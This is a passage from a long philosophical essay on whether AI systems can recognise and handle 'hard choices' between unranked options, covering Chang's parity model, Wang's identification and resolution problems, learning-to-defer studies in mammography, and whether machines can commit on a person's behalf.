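The first condition, completeness, rules out unranked options. Bowling and colleagues cite Chang here and distinguish being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana from having no preference at all. They note that the mathematician Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962. The reward hypothesis holds only for goals that don't involve hard choices, so it gives no reason to think that a score can represent them.

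Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) drew the same conclusion in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They say that a reward function can encode only goals that leave no room for incomparability or incommensurability, and they ask researchers to be open to other ways of stating goals. One of their examples is a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which may have no common "currency". Completeness alone doesn't require a common currency, but all five conditions together produce a common scale. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Some specialists therefore accept much of Goodman's claim about single rewards, which is narrower than his conclusion about AI in general.

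### The identification problem

Engineers often give machines several objectives, and some methods for doing so don't combine the objectives into one score. Wang argues that these methods can't represent hard choices either. In Wang's sense, an agent identifies a hard choice if it can tell unranked options apart from options that are equal or clearly ranked. Wang calls current AI agents' failure to do this the identification problem.

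A weighted sum fails to represent a hard choice, for the reason given in the proof. It would rank one city above the other for the traveller choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona.

The main alternative is to list the undominated options. One option dominates another if it is better in some respect and worse in none. Wang describes researchers who used this method to study how far donated livers should travel in the United States. They simulated hundreds of policies and recorded the total deaths, the differences between regions and the distances travelled under each. They then ruled out the dominated policies and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

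Lisbon and Barcelona would both appear on a list of undominated options. But so would the options in many choices that aren't hard, as Wang's examples show.

| Options | How they compare | Does either dominate? |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the Holocaust, or a piece of cake | The first is far better | No, because only the second includes cake |
| 3 apples and 4 oranges, or 1 apple and 7 oranges, for someone who is indifferent | Equally good | No |
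| The same fruit, for someone who would still have no preference if one option improved slightly | Unranked | No |

A machine that treated every undominated pair as a hard choice would find hard choices almost everywhere.

Another idea is to treat a machine's uncertainty as a possible sign of a hard choice. Many systems give each possible action a probability, and engineers use entropy to measure how evenly these probabilities are spread. With two actions, entropy is 1 bit when the probabilities are 50% and 50%, and about 0.47 bits when they are 10% and 90%. Wang objects that high entropy could just as well mean that the options are equal or that the machine lacks information.

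That is right about a single measurement, but several measurements could show more. If a slight improvement to one option shifts the probabilities sharply, the options were probably close to equal. If the probabilities barely move, the options may be unranked, though, as with Alice, this would not rule out uncertainty.

Wang thinks the identification problem matters partly because most people have no exact rate at which they would trade one value for another. Even if experts in ethics agreed on every value that a machine should respect, and agreed that a certain choice was hard, the machine would still rank the options. The problem also makes people's choices an unreliable guide for training. Someone who went to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by deliberating, and the booking looks the same in each case.

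Wang adds that we would distrust Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy, and might distrust a machine for the same reason. This argument is less convincing, since people trust route planners that never treat a choice as hard. It is stronger for machines that make serious moral decisions.

None of this limits what computers can do. Wang proposes a machine with several scoring functions that treats a choice as hard when the functions disagree.

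### Criticism of Goodman and Chang

Wang agrees with Goodman and Chang that current AI doesn't allow for hard choices, but finds their arguments inadequate. Chang doesn't say what sort of AI she means. Goodman discusses only supervised and reinforcement learning, and he wrote before the release of ChatGPT. Wang also objects that neither explains why machines must be able to identify hard choices, even though people have long relied on ordinary software that can't.

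These criticisms are fair, but the comparison with ordinary software has limits. As Wang says, AI systems often do more general work with less supervision, so the same flaw can matter more.

Wang also objects that Goodman and Chang define hard choices in terms of reasons, which no current machine responds to. Suppose a car could arrive slightly earlier by taking a 50% risk of killing a pedestrian. A well-designed driving program would always refuse, as a good driver would, but on Wang's view only the driver refuses for a reason. Even if Wang is right, the objection is weak. When a machine acts for someone, that person's reasons make the choice hard, and the machine might detect that it is hard without having reasons of its own.

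### Language models and agents

A large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, will readily produce an answer that describes the choice facing Sartre's student as hard and explains what counted in favour of each option. The proof doesn't rule this out, even though developers often train such a model using a second program, called a reward model, that gives each possible answer one score. "Neither option is better" is one of the possible answers, and it can have the highest score.

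Wang doesn't think such an answer shows that the model has identified a hard choice. According to Wang, a model that discusses Lisbon and Barcelona is playing the role of someone choosing between them, and it has no aim of enjoying the seafood or saving money. It may be a good adviser, but the traveller makes the choice.

Wang accepts that a model could in theory learn to label hard choices as people do, but doubts this is feasible. Records of people's choices rarely show whether the options were unranked, equal or merely uncertain. Most people don't know these distinctions, and a small group of experts who did would not represent the public. Wang also thinks predicting people's labels is very different from deliberating about how the options compare.

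Some developers train language models to follow a written list of principles, a method called Constitutional AI. Wang doesn't think this helps, because the training still turns any trade-offs between the principles into a single score.

Wang's view is most plausible for a chatbot that answers a question and stops. But developers now also give language models tools and let them work for hours with little supervision. Wang mentions such agents and says they work in the same way as other language models. Suppose, though, that a traveller tells an agent to arrange a holiday, and it compares several cities, settles on Lisbon and pays for the flights. The traveller chose to delegate but did not choose Lisbon over the other cities, so if the agent didn't either, nobody did.

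The point about seafood would also rule out a self-driving car's planner, which Wang treats as a decision-maker even though it doesn't want a comfortable ride. Wang could reply that the planner's objective function is at least about possible paths, whereas a language model learns to predict text. This difference is real for a model trained only on text, but smaller for agents that developers also train on completed tasks, for example by rewarding code that passes its tests. The reward then depends on what the agent's actions achieve.

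It seems best to say that these agents make choices, however they work inside, but they don't necessarily identify the hard ones. An agent could write that Lisbon and Barcelona are unranked and then book whichever it looked up first. To count as identifying a hard choice, it should also act differently, perhaps by asking the traveller or by reporting that it picked arbitrarily. This matters more in long tasks, where an agent may face many such choices, each affecting the next, while the user sees only the final result.

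### How language models respond to conflicting values

Researchers have mostly studied what models answer when values conflict. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) tested 28 early models and found that most were uncertain when a moral scenario was ambiguous, but most of the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were still highly confident.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with models that are now a few generations old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of 14 questions described two patients by their age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and asked who should receive a kidney. Each model answered the full set 60 times. People went against the majority's choice in 17.31% of their answers, compared with 0.24% to 6.19% for the models.

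These figures show that people disagree with one another, but not that any of them hesitated. One person who answered the same questions 60 times might be as consistent as a model. A second experiment is more relevant, because it let people and models toss a coin instead of choosing a patient. People used this option in most scenarios, but the models rarely did. The models remained decisive when the researchers replaced the coin toss with answers such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". People might toss a coin because they find two patients unranked, but also because they think the patients are equal, feel unsure or don't want to be responsible.

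Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models further on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. None of the four had tossed a coin before this training. Afterwards all of them often did, but more than 60% of their coin tosses came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

The models could not have avoided all of these errors. Their input described the patients but not the person whose decision they had to predict, and people differ in when they toss a coin. The best of the four models predicted 65.83% of the decisions correctly, and a simple neural network trained only on these decisions did about as well, at 66.56%. Both may have been close to the limit of what anyone could predict from the descriptions of the patients alone.

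Some of this decisiveness may come from the data that developers use to teach models which answers people prefer. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues studied two collections of such data, in which annotators had picked the better of two answers. For each pair, they checked which answer was favoured by each principle on a list. In one example, a user who feels tired asks for health advice. Accuracy, referring people to experts and reducing anxiety are all desirable, but they favour different answers.

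When principles conflict, or when none clearly favours either answer, annotators must use their discretion. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) notes that such cases made up a large part of the data. Annotators also disagreed when all the relevant principles favoured the same answer, which suggests that they sometimes used their discretion arbitrarily. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models could learn to balance the principles much as the annotators did, but that language models trained with those reward models did not always do so. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet balanced the principles quite differently from people.

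Reward models of this kind usually use the formula that described Alice's choices, with answers in place of desserts. If annotators split evenly between two answers, the formula gives both the same score, whether the annotators thought the answers equally good, could not rank them or disagreed with one another. The language model therefore learns from scores that don't show whether the choice was hard.

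Wang points out that a conflict between principles shows only that neither answer dominates the other. One principle might matter far more, which would make the choice easy. Wang has a similar reservation about a 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues on evaluating models' moral competence, because a model can be sensitive to many considerations without recognising unranked options. Wang treats work on moral uncertainty, such as a 2026 study by Kwon and colleagues, as addressing a separate problem. In Wang's view, no study has shown that language models can identify unranked options.

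Researchers could easily run a more direct test by repeating Messerli and Reuter's experiments on a language model, using many pairs of options and offering separate answers for "equal", "unranked" and "unsure". They could then run the same model as an agent and check whether it handles the choices it labelled unranked differently from the rest.

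## Machines built to flag hard choices and return them to people

Most software that compares two options can report that the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. Ruth Chang thinks engineers should add a fourth output, "hard choice". A machine that gave this output would stop and wait for a person, whose answer would settle the case and change how the machine handled later ones. She calls this design the parity model.

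### Chang's parity model

Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* outlines how the design would work in recruitment:

1. Engineers give the system criteria for judging applicants.
2. The system compares the applicants and ranks them where it can.
3. When two applicants are on a par, it flags the choice to the hiring committee.
4. The committee works out which values matter most in this situation and chooses.
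5. The committee's answer also changes the algorithm for future cases.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang mentions existing systems that involve people in other ways, such as machines that learn a person's goals by observing them and programs in which a person enters a weight for each factor. A machine that observes people is designed to discover goals they already have, but in the parity model a person may settle the choice by making a new commitment.

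Chang doesn't think it's enough for the machine to predict that commitment. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports a talk in which Chang argued that machines may be able to predict how people would commit, but that human and machine values will diverge if nobody actually commits. Even if an accurate prediction gives the committee the applicant it would have chosen anyway, the committee may never learn that it had a choice to make, and it can't reconsider a priority it doesn't know it has adopted.

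Cherwell's interviewer suggested to Chang that a machine which ignored hard choices would still do fine in most cases, because most are easy. She replied by comparing the machine to well-meaning parents who have firm ideas about their child's career, marriage and home. Even if none of their choices is bad, a child who follows them all becomes the person the parents wanted. This is a good reason for a machine to consult people about choices that shape their lives, but a much weaker reason to interrupt an office manager whose software is choosing between two paper suppliers.

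Chang also argues that people would want to redesign a machine that couldn't recognise equality, so they should want to redesign one that can't recognise parity. But a machine that couldn't recognise equality would usually do no harm, because it would just choose one of two equally good options. A fourth output, for parity, is worth having only if something different should happen when the machine reaches it, so the argument for the parity model depends on the argument for consulting people.

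Chang leads the project with Nick Hawes, a professor of artificial intelligence. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* lists it among 20 projects that won UK government seed grants of up to £200,000. The one-year project uses simplified "toy" models. Besides the recruitment system, the team is prototyping an app that uses a large language model to help people with personal decisions. The app judges whether a choice is hard, goes through the values at stake, then asks the user about possible commitments.

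In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues that AI can help people create new reasons when they commit to an option, but can't make one option the rational choice if the options' values don't already do so. Recognising hard choices may be more difficult for the app than helping people commit, since the language models that Dickerson and colleagues trained on kidney decisions mostly tossed coins in the wrong cases.

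The project does not appear to have published any results yet. The McCusker Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Value Alignment*, an announcement of a lecture by Chang in August 2026, describes work under way on systems based on language models and on symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. None of these descriptions explains how to tell hard choices from easy ones, which is Wang's identification problem.

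### Scoring rules that must agree

Wang sketches such a method, based on a comparison by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. They suggest that a person facing a hard choice is like a jury whose members each rank the options in a different but permissible way. Wang's machine would have several scoring rules, together called an ensemble, that use the same criteria but weight them slightly differently. If every rule scores the same option highest, the machine ranks that option first. If every rule gives the options equal scores, it ranks them equally. If different rules score different options highest, it classes the choice as hard.

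Suppose a company is choosing between two applicants. P scores 9 for productivity and 4 for teamwork, and Q scores 5 and 8. If productivity has weight w and teamwork has weight 1 − w, their totals are

P: 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w

Q: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w.

P has the higher total only if w is greater than 0.5. If the company considers any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 acceptable, some of those weights favour P and others favour Q, so the machine flags the case. The table also shows what P's totals would be if both scores were 0.4 or 1 point higher.

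| Weight of productivity | Q | P | P with 0.4 more on both | P with 1 more on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Adding 0.4 to both of P's scores lowers the weight at which P overtakes Q from 0.5 to 0.45. This is still inside the acceptable range, so the machine flags the case again. Adding 1 instead lowers the weight to 0.375, which is outside the range, so P wins under every acceptable rule.

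The ensemble can therefore reproduce all three judgements in the dessert example, which no single score can do. The slightly improved P beats the original P under every rule, but neither version beats Q under every rule or loses to it under every rule.

It also avoids a problem with listing undominated options. Suppose a third applicant, R, scores 6 on both criteria. R is more productive than Q, so Q doesn't dominate R, and R would stay on a list of undominated applicants. But R's total is 6 under every acceptable rule, while Q's is between 6.2 and 6.8, so the machine can drop R without consulting anyone.

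Engineers already use ranges of weights in robust optimisation, a family of methods for making decisions under uncertainty. A typical method chooses the option with the best worst-case result. P's lowest total is 6 and Q's is 6.2, so this method would choose Q. Wang points out that robust optimisation assumes one set of weights is correct but unknown, whereas the ensemble assumes that no single set is correct.

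Wang does not try to show that the ensemble is feasible, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single rule. The ensemble would also draw a sharper line than people do between hard choices and other choices. It would flag the case if both of P's scores rose by 0.79, but not if they rose by 0.81. This line resembles the exact salary at which one career supposedly becomes better than another, but it does little harm here because the company can treat it as a convenient cut-off.

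Bad scores are a more serious problem. In the talk that Cheng describes, Chang criticised hiring algorithms that look for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current employees, because such algorithms may mark people down for belonging to a different demographic group. If the productivity scores came from one of these algorithms, every rule in the ensemble would use them, and the rules could all select the same wrong applicant. Chang proposes building small, specialised systems that mostly use evaluative facts directly instead of stand-ins for them. How a machine would get those facts is still unclear.

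### How one commitment settles later cases

Suppose the committee discusses P and Q and commits to productivity. It raises the lowest acceptable weight from 0.4 to 0.55, and P now wins under every rule. The change also affects later applicants:

- S scores 8 for productivity and 5 for teamwork, and T scores 6 and 7. S overtakes T at a weight of 0.5. The machine would have flagged this pair before, but now it chooses S.
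- U scores 8 and 4, and V scores 5 and 8. U overtakes V at about 0.57, which is still inside the range, so the machine flags the pair.

The committee's choice of P is not enough to justify the new range, because the committee may have picked P arbitrarily or liked something about P that the scores don't measure. The machine therefore has to prompt the committee to say whether it is committing to a priority or only choosing an applicant. It should also let the committee widen the range again, because in Chang's view people can drop their commitments.

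Turning a commitment into a weight makes it more general than it is in Chang's theory, where a person commits to a feature of a particular option. This suits an employer, who should treat applicants with similar scores alike, although in deciding about P the committee also rejects T, whom it has never discussed. It suits private life less well, because a woman who commits to her boyfriend Harry doesn't commit to every man with similar qualities.

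A machine could also learn the range by asking the committee to compare many pairs of applicants. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study what happens when such questions force people to choose. They model a person as having several priorities that can conflict, such as saving as many people as possible and saving her own family. She is conflicted when choosing between her mother and 1,000 strangers, but indifferent when choosing whether a trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If she has to name one option in both cases, her answers don't record whether she was conflicted or indifferent.

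In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately. This might help because if a committee member can't rank applicants P and Q, the machine learns that 0.5 is probably inside her range, but if it forces her to answer, it may treat an arbitrary choice as a priority. Wang doubts that most people can tell unranked options from equal ones. Flanigan and Si's result partly answers this worry, because the "undecided" answer sped up learning even though it covered both conflict and indifference. However, real people, unlike the simulated respondents, might say they are undecided just to avoid a difficult question.

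Comparing pairs also misses priorities that concern the whole set of decisions. Flanigan and Si give the example of someone who wants a rule not to harm protected groups disproportionately. What this requires in one case depends on what the rule does in the others. Similarly, a committee may value Q's teamwork more after hiring five people like P. To account for this, the machine would have to show the committee the pattern of its decisions as well as the next flagged pair.

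### Deferring because a prediction is uncertain

Many machines already pass cases to people, but usually because they might get the answer wrong. In a method called learning to defer, a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to give to a human expert. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, describe the standard approach. If g is the probability that the machine keeps a case, training tries to minimise the average of

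g × (1 if the machine is wrong, otherwise 0) + (1 − g) × (1 if the person is wrong, otherwise 0).

If the machine has a 20% chance of error on some type of case and the expert has a 10% chance, the machine should defer to the expert. This rule makes sense only if each case has a correct answer to compare their answers with.

Breast cancer screening usually meets this condition, because doctors can eventually find out whether a woman had cancer. Verboom and colleagues tested a strategy on 41,469 Dutch mammograms from 15,522 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The AI decided whether to recall a woman only when it was confident, and two radiologists read the other mammograms. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that the strategy would have cut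 radiologists' workload by 38% with similar rates of recall and cancer detection. The study was retrospective, so no woman's care depended on the AI's confidence. A researcher quoted by RSNA, which publishes the journal *Radiology*, thinks some women could eventually go home without a radiologist seeing their mammogram, but says "We're not there yet".

The best trial evidence comes from a system that instead allocates radiologists' time by risk. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI scored the mammograms of about half of them from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The rate of cancer diagnosed between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, 2026). Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI (Lund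 University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

These results show that dividing work between people and machines can save a lot of labour without making outcomes worse. They don't show that it would work for hard choices, because people play a different role in those. A radiologist who receives an uncertain case contributes skill and sometimes extra facts. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a study in which AI flagged mammograms for an additional human review. The readers dismissed more than half of the flags after looking at the women's earlier images. In a hard choice, by contrast, a hiring committee may know nothing about P and Q that the machine doesn't and still be the right body to decide between them.

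A machine's confidence can also be a poor guide to whether a choice is hard. A program trained on the committee's past decisions might predict with 95% confidence that the committee will choose P. A program that used learning to defer would then probably not consult anyone, even if the applicants were on a par.

Conversely, a case with uncertain facts may have a clear answer. Suppose the company isn't sure whether P's productivity score should be 9 or 6. The choice is hard if the score is 9, but if it is 6, P's total is at most 5.2 and Q wins under every acceptable rule. The machine should therefore request another reference or a work sample before consulting the committee about its values. A well-designed system would need both kinds of flag and would have to show people which one it was raising.

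### Who sets the range, and how many cases come back

Someone has to decide that weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are acceptable. If the range were 0.3 to 0.7, the machine would flag even the applicant who was a full point better than P on both criteria. If an engineer narrowed it to 0.52–0.6 to reduce interruptions, the original P would win and the committee would never see the case. A change that looks technical can therefore settle a hard choice, and the company that pays for the committee's time has an incentive to make such changes.

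Chang developed her theory for a single person or authority, but managers, employees and applicants may all have views about the range. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends her idea of parity to groups with different stakes in a system and draws attention to their power struggles over how to resolve hard choices. A range that included every group's preferred weight would be fair in one way, but the machine might then flag almost everything. The machine would also flag disagreements between groups as hard choices. If managers all favour 0.7 and employees all favour 0.3, they disagree, but possibly none of them finds the choice hard.

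The GEMINI study measured the effect of changing an AI's sensitivity. At the more sensitive setting, the AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for additional review, and doctors recalled 55 women and diagnosed 11 cancers. In a simulation of a less sensitive setting, it flagged 896 and would have found 10 of the 11 cancers. Hospitals can therefore weigh one missed cancer against 449 extra reviews. A company that narrows the range of choices its machine flags as hard can't make a similar comparison, because no later test will reveal which flags were needed.

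Hard choices probably also take longer to review than flagged mammograms. Readers in GEMINI dealt with about 90% of the flagged mammograms at least as fast as a routine one, which takes 59 seconds on average. A committee could hardly reconsider its priorities in a minute, and if it tried, it would probably start approving whichever option appeared first on the screen.

People also get tired. Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the typical number. Their system counts the cases it has given to a person and keeps that person's share of the work within set limits. In one of their simulations, the expert's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the expert warms up, and later falls towards 70%. The system may give a difficult case to a fresh expert but decide a similar one itself once the expert is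 tired. The system was more accurate than earlier methods on four sets of images, though all the experts were simulated. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which experts' accuracy and availability change over time.

A limit on the committee's workload is easy to justify when the machine is more accurate than a tired person, but harder to justify for hard choices, where the machine is no more accurate than the committee because there is no correct answer. If the machine decided these cases once the committee reached its daily limit, the result would depend on when the applicant applied. It would be better to let such cases wait, or to group similar ones so the committee can settle them together.

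The machine can also do more analysis before it returns a choice to people. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a language model should answer directly only when a single answer follows from what the user has told it. Otherwise it should ask for clarification, give conditional answers, or, if the user needs a decision, recommend an option and state its assumptions. It should not just call the options equally good, because that claim may also be unsupported. For the applicants, a conditional answer would be "P if productivity matters more than teamwork, Q if it matters less". A committee could respond to that much faster than to two complete files.

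### When there is no time to ask

A self-driving car might face many hard choices on one journey, such as how to divide a small risk between its passengers and a cyclist. Wang argues that handing all of these choices to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. The same is probably true of high-speed trading and some medical and military systems. Wang compares three things a machine could do after identifying a hard choice: defer to a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve the choice itself.

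Deferring to a person takes time, but the person doesn't always have to decide during the journey. Regulators, engineers or passengers could narrow the range of acceptable weights beforehand, and engineers could review the flagged cases afterwards and adjust the range. People would still make the commitments, which would preserve much of what Chang wants. She is also involved in an early-stage military project, led by Goodman, that could use this approach. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law, the project aims to build personalised algorithms that recognise the hard choices commanders face in war games and in the field. A commander could deliberate during a war game about priorities that would later apply in battle. However, people deciding in advance may not foresee the case that matters, or may judge it differently when it is real.

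Picking at random is fast and takes little computation, and Wang notes that it may be fairer. Wang accepts it for small hard choices, but Chang does not. If a self-driving car could pass a parked van by either of two unranked paths, it should pick one at random and keep to it unless the other becomes clearly better. If it picked again at every moment, it would swerve between them.

Wang also worries that randomising weakens the link between an agent's internal states and its choices, and so makes the agent less accountable. This matters less if people are accountable for what the machine does. The engineers who decided that the car should choose at random are as responsible for that decision as for any other part of its design.

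To resolve a hard choice in Wang's sense, the machine would have to form a preference where it had none, by deliberating and changing its own objectives, as people sometimes do. Wang says no known technology lets machines do this as people do. Some programs can modify their own reward functions, but only within frameworks that people have designed for human purposes. Even if machines could do it, their goals might move away from ours and become harder to trace, and we may think that people should make some trade-offs themselves. Wang sees a reason to try giving machines this ability if in some cases neither deferral nor arbitrary picking is suitable, but does not reach a verdict.

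There may be few such cases. In hiring, the committee has time to decide, and a machine that revised its own priorities in June could reject someone with the same scores as a person it had hired in May. On the road, people can set the priorities in advance. The strongest case is a grave emergency that nobody foresaw, such as when a rescue robot has lost radio contact and can reach only one of two trapped people. But most scenarios in the kidney study suggest that many people would consider a coin toss fair there, and they might well prefer it to a robot that ranked the two lives by priorities it had set itself.

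## Whether a hard personal choice can be made by someone or something else

The rescue robot had to choose between two strangers. When a choice is mainly about the chooser's own life, as with a career, there is a further argument for not leaving it to a machine. It builds on Chang's theory that people can create new reasons for an option by committing to it:

1. In a hard choice, the reasons a person already has do not settle what she should do.
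2. By committing to one option, she can create a further reason that does settle it.
3. Nobody else can make that commitment for her.
4. So no machine's output can do the work of her commitment.

The argument is meant to apply even if machines make no mistakes. Villiger, who accepts much of it, assumes that AI systems work under ideal conditions and draw the right conclusions from whatever data exist.

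If choices are hard only because the person is ignorant of something, the argument fails, because the person's existing reasons would favour one option or show that the two are equal. It also fails if willing something can't create a reason, as some of Chang's critics think. Someone who agrees with Chang on both points still has to show that a hard choice requires a commitment and that people can't delegate commitments.

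### Whether anyone can commit for another person

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots can't create reasons by committing. They liken a commitment to a promise, a signed contract or a motion passed at a meeting, each of which creates reasons because someone with the right authority has acted in a certain way. A robot may end up doing one thing rather than another, but it has no will to exercise and no personal authority for others to respect.

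Laitinen and Sahlgren raise three objections to having the robot's designers commit in advance by programming it always to choose option P over option R when the two are on a par. First, the robot would not recognise the choice as hard, because its settings would rank P higher. Second, it would still face new hard choices, for example between P and a slightly improved R. Third, the designers may lack the authority to commit for anyone else. Similarly, an engineer who builds a faulty voting machine has power over an election but has not cast anyone's vote.

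Users have authority over their own lives and could adjust a robot's settings to match their values, but those settings would still leave some hard choices unresolved. The robot could stop and phone its user whenever it faced one, though it would then no longer be fully autonomous.

Laitinen and Sahlgren recognise that the point about new hard choices applies equally to people. Someone can make two promises that turn out to conflict, with neither weightier than the other. The objection about authority is stronger, but the comparison with contracts counts against it. A client can authorise a lawyer to sign a contract that binds the client, so people can exercise some powers to create reasons through a representative.

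The best reply is that a contract binds people through a public act, which the law allows a representative to perform, whereas a commitment in Chang's sense is an act of a person's own will. A lawyer can deliver a client's apology but can't be sorry on the client's behalf, and committing seems more like being sorry. If Chang is right about what commitments are, then almost by definition nobody can make one for someone else, but it doesn't follow that every hard choice requires a commitment.

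### Machines that revise their own aims

Wang reaches a related conclusion without relying on Chang's theory of reasons. Wang says machines cannot settle a hard choice by deliberating until they form a preference, and calls this the "resolution problem". If Sartre's student had decided to join the fight through such deliberation, in Wang's view, he would have remade himself, and his choice would have had a significance that a coin toss lacks. A machine can select an option by dropping all but one of its scoring rules, but Wang doesn't count this as resolving the choice, because deliberation hasn't changed the machine's aims.

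Wang contrasts people with programs that modify their own reward functions. These programs do so only under rules that people designed for human purposes. Surroundings shape people too, but Wang thinks people do not usually revise their aims to serve some higher being.

This contrast is less sharp than it seems. Parents may have a child because they want someone to take over the farm, and the child may still grow up to care about something else. Being made for a purpose does not by itself prevent anyone from questioning that purpose. Whether a machine could question its purpose is partly a technical question, and the answer may change.

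Wang is undecided about whether people should build machines that can resolve hard choices. To resolve one, a machine would need to adjust its aims only within certain limits. This requires much less autonomy than setting all its own goals, though the limits may be difficult to draw. But Wang also thinks that if people ever hold AI systems accountable for hard choices, the systems will have to resolve them rather than pick at random. Wang admits that most philosophers seem sceptical about holding machines accountable at all.

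Solving the resolution problem would make less difference to personal choices than one might expect. Suppose a machine deliberated about whether a student should go into law or philosophy, revised its aims and came to prefer law. This would change the machine's aims but not the student's. She might value its preference as she would a thoughtful friend's opinion, but she would still have to decide what to do with it.

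### A machine that predicts the commitment perfectly

Suppose instead that a machine can always correctly predict which career the student will commit to. Whether the machine could replace her commitment depends on how it uses the prediction.

If a machine predicts which of two careers a woman will choose but keeps the prediction in a sealed envelope until she decides, the choice is still hers. She thinks about both careers, commits to law, and later opens the envelope to find the word "law". The prediction was right because she committed to law, and it played no part in her decision.

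Now suppose the machine enrols her in law school before she has thought about it. She never makes the commitment, so the machine can only have predicted what she *would have* committed to. On Chang's theory, reasons of this kind come from actually willing something. Someone who would have promised to lend her car if a friend had asked has not promised anything. Likewise, the student has not committed to law, so she has no more reason to be at law school than in a philosophy department.

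But she has no less reason either, since the careers were on a par, and she can still commit to law once she is there. Chang's example of the woman and her boyfriend Harry shows that people can commit to something they are already involved in. The machine has deprived the student only of an occasion to commit. That is a real loss if it matters to her that she chose her own career, but it is smaller than the argument suggests.

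Announcing the machine's prediction to the student could also affect her choice. She might be stubborn enough always to do the opposite, which would make any announced prediction wrong, or the announcement might sway her towards the predicted option. Villiger, drawing on work by the philosopher Sharadin, describes a similar problem with software that recommends films. Its predictions can become more accurate because it learns what viewers like or because it changes what they like. A viewer who keeps accepting the recommended films, because searching for better ones takes time, may grow to like them through repeated exposure. So even if every announced prediction came true, that would not show that the predictions matched what people would have committed to on their own.

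### A person who commits to obeying the machine

A more difficult case is a person who sincerely commits to following the machine's advice, whatever it is. Queloz, in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that this commitment doesn't free her from making decisions. If the advice is to leave her job, she still has to decide when and how to leave.

This is true but not very reassuring, because the machine could answer those questions too, by telling her to resign by email at nine on Monday. Queloz also says that she must conclude for herself that she should follow the machine's recommendation. But a soldier who obeys an order reaches the same sort of conclusion, and most people would still say that the officer made the decision.

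Villiger thinks it would be inappropriate to ask ChatGPT which career to choose and simply commit to its answer. In his view, the commitment would not rest on any reasons, because language models produce text, not reasons. But the person may have good reasons for committing to whatever the machine answers. Perhaps its earlier suggestions worked out well, or she wants to stop agonising. People have made such commitments for centuries. A nun who takes a vow of obedience lets a superior decide where she will live and what work she will do, and few people would deny that she has committed herself to something.

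In Chang's terms, the person who obeys the machine has put herself behind one feature of an option, namely that the machine recommended it. Chang limits which features can count as reasons, but a trusted adviser's recommendation is not as plainly irrelevant as the red shoes in Chang's example. If it can count, the person's single commitment to the machine's recommendations allows them to settle many of her later choices.

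The argument therefore shows only that a machine's output can't replace all of a person's commitments. The output can still settle a particular choice once she has committed to following it. She remains responsible for delegating, as Sartre's student would have been for choosing his adviser. On Chang's account, she can also drop the commitment whenever she likes. The better objection to her way of life is the one Tenenbaum makes to Jeri, who followed a planner's instructions without understanding what made them right.

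### Lisbon or Barcelona

The argument also applies to Wang's traveller. Her reasons do not settle whether to visit Lisbon or Barcelona, she could commit to one of them, and nobody else could make that commitment for her. Yet it seems harmless for her to let a machine pick.

The argument that a machine can't commit for someone doesn't show that she ought to commit. Chang herself accepts that people can drift into an option without committing to it. Villiger adds that a drifter who doesn't want to choose can use an AI system as a coin toss. An argument against delegating a particular choice must therefore also show that the person should settle that choice by committing.

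That premise is much more plausible for careers than for holidays. If a woman commits to law for the sake of financial security, the reason she creates can guide her for decades, for example when a friend invites her to join a risky business. A reason to prefer Lisbon is of little use to the traveller after she flies home. People may also want to look back on their careers as something they chose, and few feel this way about a holiday.

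### How a machine can help someone to commit

Villiger thinks machines can do more for people facing hard choices than toss coins. He describes two ways a conversation with a language model can help someone commit. The conversation may prompt her to reflect until she arrives at a new reason of her own. Or she may adopt a reason from the model's text, in which case some of the reason's content comes from the machine.

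His example is a person choosing between becoming a physician, to help others, and becoming a philosopher, to pursue truth. While talking to the model, she may realise that she wants to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being, and commit to medicine. Or she may read in its answer that a person could pursue truth whether or not it is useful, decide that she wants to be that kind of person, and commit to philosophy.

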